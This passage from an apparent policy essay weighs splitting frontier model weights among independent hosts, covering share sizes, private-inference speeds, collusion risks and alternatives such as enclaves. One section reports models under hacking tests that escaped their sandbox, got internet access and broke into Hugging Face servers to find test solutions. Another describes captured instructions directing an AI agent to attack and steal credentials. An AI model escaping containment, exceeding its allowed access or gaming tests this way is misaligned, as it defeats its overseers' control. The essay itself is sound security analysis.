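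*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that the largest public models now have more than a trillion parameters. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.05 trillion weights takes up 2.1 terabytes.

| Form of storage | Bytes per weight | Size per host |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | 2 | 2.1 TB |
| Additive shares of 64 binary digits | 8 | 8.4 TB |
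| Three-party replicated shares | 16 | 16.8 TB |

Shares take up more room because each one must look random over the whole range of numbers used in the calculation. That range must be wide enough for the products of many multiplications, and Dong and colleagues give 64 bits as an example. Replicated sharing doubles the size because every host stores two of the three parts.

World's servers used Nvidia H100 processors, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The readable model would fill 27 of them. Each host in the three-party system would need 210 just to hold its shares, for a total of 630.

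The larger files would burden the hosts more than they would slow a thief, because a thief who knows that the weights are small can ignore the leading digits of each share. Suppose the arithmetic runs modulo 10,000 and a weight of 7 is split into the shares 4,839 and 5,168. The last digits, 9 and 8, add up to 17, which ends in 7, so they are enough to recover the weight. If the last 20 of the 64 binary digits are enough, the thief has to copy only about 2.6 TB of each 8.4 TB set of shares.

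### Minutes or hours for each token

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and repeats its calculation for each one. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems that keep queries, weights or both secret during this calculation. The largest model any of them ran with conventional protection has 13 billion parameters and dates from 2024. In 2025 and 2026, the largest systems that used the whole model for every token ran models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

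The review includes these published results for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| System | Who computes | Time per token | Traffic per token | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | Three hosts | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | Local network at 20 gigabits per second |
| SIGMA, 2024 | Two parties and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | Graphics processors; preparation not counted |
| BumbleBee, 2025 | Two parties | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | Ordinary processors |
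| NEXUS, 2025 | One server, on encrypted queries | 52 seconds | Not given | Four graphics processors, 32 queries at once |

The rows are not a ranking, since Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 pairs of systems was directly comparable. SIGMA looks fastest partly because its time excludes the preparation, in which a dealer creates 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys for each query. NEXUS would take about 28 minutes per token for a single query. Dong and colleagues say PUMA takes about five minutes to produce one token, while the 164 seconds is the time for the second token, after the hosts have processed the query.

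Only PUMA's row describes what the developer in the proposal wants. In the usual two-party design, the parties are the model's owner and the user. The protocol hides the weights from the user, but the owner's server still holds them in readable form, so an intruder or a cloud company could copy them. Das and colleagues also note that multiplying by weights takes more resources when the weights are also in shares.

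Newer work has made parts of the calculation faster. *MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets the hosts skip the earlier tokens that matter least to the next one, which roughly halved the time per token and cut traffic by a factor of 3.4 to 8.4 compared with earlier methods. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on SIGMA's speed by 24 to 50 percent, but it treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise, so the result is weak evidence of the overhead of hiding them.

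These gains are small compared with the remaining gap in speed between private and ordinary systems. Das and colleagues estimate that a private system with 70 billion parameters would be a thousand to a hundred thousand times slower than an ordinary one, which takes tens of milliseconds per token. For a three-host system like PUMA, they project 27 minutes per token at 70 billion parameters, and 2.6 hours and 119 gigabytes of traffic at 405 billion. They regard these projections as a guide to scale, not predicted running times.

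The same rule gives nearly seven hours and about 310 gigabytes per token for 1.05 trillion parameters, so an answer of 300 tokens would take twelve weeks. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the fraction were 32 billion, the time would fall to about twelve minutes per token, plus the work of hiding from the hosts which parts of the model each token used. (If the hosts could see this, they might learn something about the query.)

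Faster connections alone would not solve the problem. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that calculating in the form MPC requires took about 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary calculation, even on a single machine with no network traffic. Those tests used small neural networks, not language models.

The hosts would also benefit from being near each other, which would make them less independent. Das and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 70 billion parameters, the traffic alone would take 24 to 77 minutes per token on a 100 megabit-per-second connection. World's designers faced a milder version of this problem and expected their servers to share a data centre.

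All of these are research systems. No company appears to have announced a public service that runs a frontier model on weights split between independent hosts.

### Who could run the hosts

Even if the calculation became fast enough, the developer would still have to find hosts that would not collude. In Denmark, the growers' association would have harmed its own members by helping Danisco read their bids. Two cloud companies would have no such reason to refuse each other. If they pooled their shares, each would get a complete copy of the model without having to pay the other. In the earlier deterrence calculation, only one operator could use the data, but here the penalties have to outweigh the gains to both companies.

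The cloud companies could not openly sell access to a stolen model without risking discovery. But they could use it internally or train their own models on its answers, and outsiders might never find out. Some of them, such as Google, also develop models. Fear of lawsuits and of losing other customers deters them from stealing a model, but the model would be unusually valuable to them.

The developer has the strongest reason to refuse to collude, and Dong and colleagues allow the model's owner to run one of the three servers. But with a threshold of two out of three, the other two hosts can rebuild the weights without the developer. The developer can prevent this only with a scheme that always requires its share, such as two out of two, although multiplication then needs heavier cryptography.

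A more basic objection to the developer acting as a host is that a developer with enough machines for 8.4 TB of shares could hold the readable 2.1 TB model on them and run it alone, at least a thousand times faster. Splitting makes sense for such a developer mainly if it distrusts its own security or wants to prevent itself from running the model without someone else's agreement. In either case it would have to destroy its readable copies, including backups, because a thief could otherwise ignore the hosts and steal one of those.

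A rival developer would gain more from a copy of the weights than almost anyone, but in a two-out-of-two scheme with the owner, it could get one only with the owner's help. Two developers could also host shares of each other's models, so that each had something to lose, much as the Estonian IT companies hosted their own figures along with their competitors'. However, Das and colleagues point out that these systems usually leave the model's architecture visible, and a host may also see how long the queries are. A rival would therefore learn how the model is built and how much people use it without colluding with anyone.

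A non-profit like ISRG has no obvious commercial use for a frontier model, which makes it the most convincing outside host in principle, but the practical obstacles are much greater than for Firefox. DAP keeps the Helper's work light so that outside organisations will take it on, whereas a host for split weights has to do a large part of every calculation. A non-profit could hardly afford hundreds of advanced processors, so the developer would probably have to pay for them and could threaten to stop paying.

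Holding part of the weights would also make the non-profit a target for better-equipped thieves than holding browser statistics does. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), from the research institute RAND, proposes 262 security controls to protect weights against organised crime and dishonest insiders. RAND designed them so that an organisation could introduce them within six to twelve months. Requiring every host to meet this standard would multiply the cost. If the hosts had weaker security than the developer, splitting the weights might make them easier to steal.

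A state body could afford the machines and would not compete for customers, but it might want the model for its intelligence services or armed forces. If the other host is a company in the same country, the state may also be able to order it to hand over its shares of the weights. A state body is more useful for stopping the developer from running a model without approval, because it could end the calculation by switching off its server, as the IT centre in the Estonian student study could.

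The pair of hosts easiest to justify would be the developer and an organisation that has no use for the model, with both shares of the weights required. Two cloud companies would be easier to find and better equipped, but neither would be a good safeguard against the other.

### How long the weights stay worth stealing

Mozilla took five years to get from its first tests to an outside operator for Firefox telemetry. A frontier model loses much of its lead over publicly available models well before that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used an index of many tests to compare the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones. In May 2026 it estimated that the open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly from its October 2025 estimate of three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

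The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applies to Epoch AI's index, open models trail by nearly eight months. The comparison is imperfect because testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

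On any of these estimates, the commercial value of secrecy falls sharply within a year. Some value remains because a thief still saves the cost of training a model and a rival can study how the developer achieved its results. Since the developer's lead is short, a developer that wants hosts to protect it must find them before the model is finished, and needs a standing arrangement that it can use for one model after another.

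The risk of misuse has a different timescale, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy of the model or correct it later. The developer of a closed model can watch for dangerous queries and block the people who send them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Nobody can do this with a stolen copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) cites a paper by Microsoft and Nvidia, which explains that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour.

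Secrecy also matters less for preventing misuse once anyone can download an equally dangerous open model, because stealing a particular model then adds little harm. But the average lag of open models is a poor guide to when that happens for a given danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, longer than the average for all tasks in May. The lag for help with biological weapons may differ too, and a developer may hold back the most dangerous abilities from any open release.

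Supporters of open models also argue that publishing weights helps defenders. According to CBS News, more than 70 companies made this case in a July 2026 letter, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open models to investigate a break-in after closed models' safeguards blocked its work. This supports publishing some models, but it doesn't make theft harmless, because a thief who keeps a stolen model private gains its abilities while defenders do not.

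A developer should therefore base the period of protection on the model's most dangerous capability, and extend it if no open model has matched that capability. Over several years, the hosts would also need to refresh their shares.

### When one flaw opens every host

The break-in at Hugging Face shows the kind of attack the hosts would have to withstand. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models could reach the outside world only through third-party software for installing packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that software to escape and gain full internet access. They then combined stolen credentials with other unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they were looking for the solutions to the test.

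The models crossed from one organisation into another, and they found the flaws themselves. An attacker with such models could exploit a flaw in software that both hosts run within minutes, leaving the hosts little time to warn each other.

Criminals have begun to automate attacks as well. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes instructions that the security firm Symantec captured with a decoy server. They directed an AI agent to find targets, exploit common web frameworks and steal databases and credentials, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Symantec says the individual techniques were not new. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the capture shows what the operators intended but not how often they succeeded. Still, an agent that searches widely for common software would find two similar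 hosts as easily as one.

Running different software on each host is still worthwhile, but it protects less as flaws become easier to find. If better tools made each break-in ten times as likely, two independent break-ins would become a hundred times as likely.

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems, of which 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones. A host for valuable weights should plan for an intruder who makes it send false messages, so most published speeds come from protocols too weak for this purpose.

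### What a developer could split instead

Some proposals avoid MPC by giving each host a readable piece of the model instead of a secret share. *Shared Model Governance* suggests dividing a model among several parties so that they control it together, because MPC is impractical for large networks. A host with most of the layers holds most of what the model has learned and might train replacements for the rest. The paper therefore tests how hard it is to restore a model's performance from some of its parameters, with access to the original training data or a simulator. The difficulty depends on the model and which part is missing.

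*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) also proposes dividing a model between several computers, and claims that the system stays secure as long as one of them is honest. Such claims need close examination if no cryptographic proof supports them. Das and colleagues report that researchers have recovered weights from systems that protected them only by shuffling, and have reconstructed users' queries from the intermediate values in systems that divided a model by layers.

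*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) splits the calculation between a machine the developer trusts and one it does not, to prevent whoever controls the untrusted machine from stealing the model. The developer would no longer need two hosts that refuse to collude, but would have to guard the trusted machine and keep it available for every query.

Splitting the weights only in storage is much easier. The vendor website private.me advertises a product that divides a model into shares, stores them in separate locations and rebuilds the model from any two. The developer could store backups and models it no longer runs this way. Nobody has to compute on the shares, so they need not be larger than the weights, and a slow connection is enough. The protection ends when a machine rebuilds the model to use it.

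For models in use, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls hardware enclaves "the only pragmatic solution" at present. A developer could combine enclaves with the arrangement Google and Accenture used for advertising reports, by encrypting the weights and splitting the key with an outside organisation. A non-profit could afford this role, because it would have to guard a short key instead of terabytes of shares. A flaw in the enclave could still expose the whole model. The outside organisation could refuse to release its part of the key for a new machine, but it could not take back a key that an intruder had already copied.
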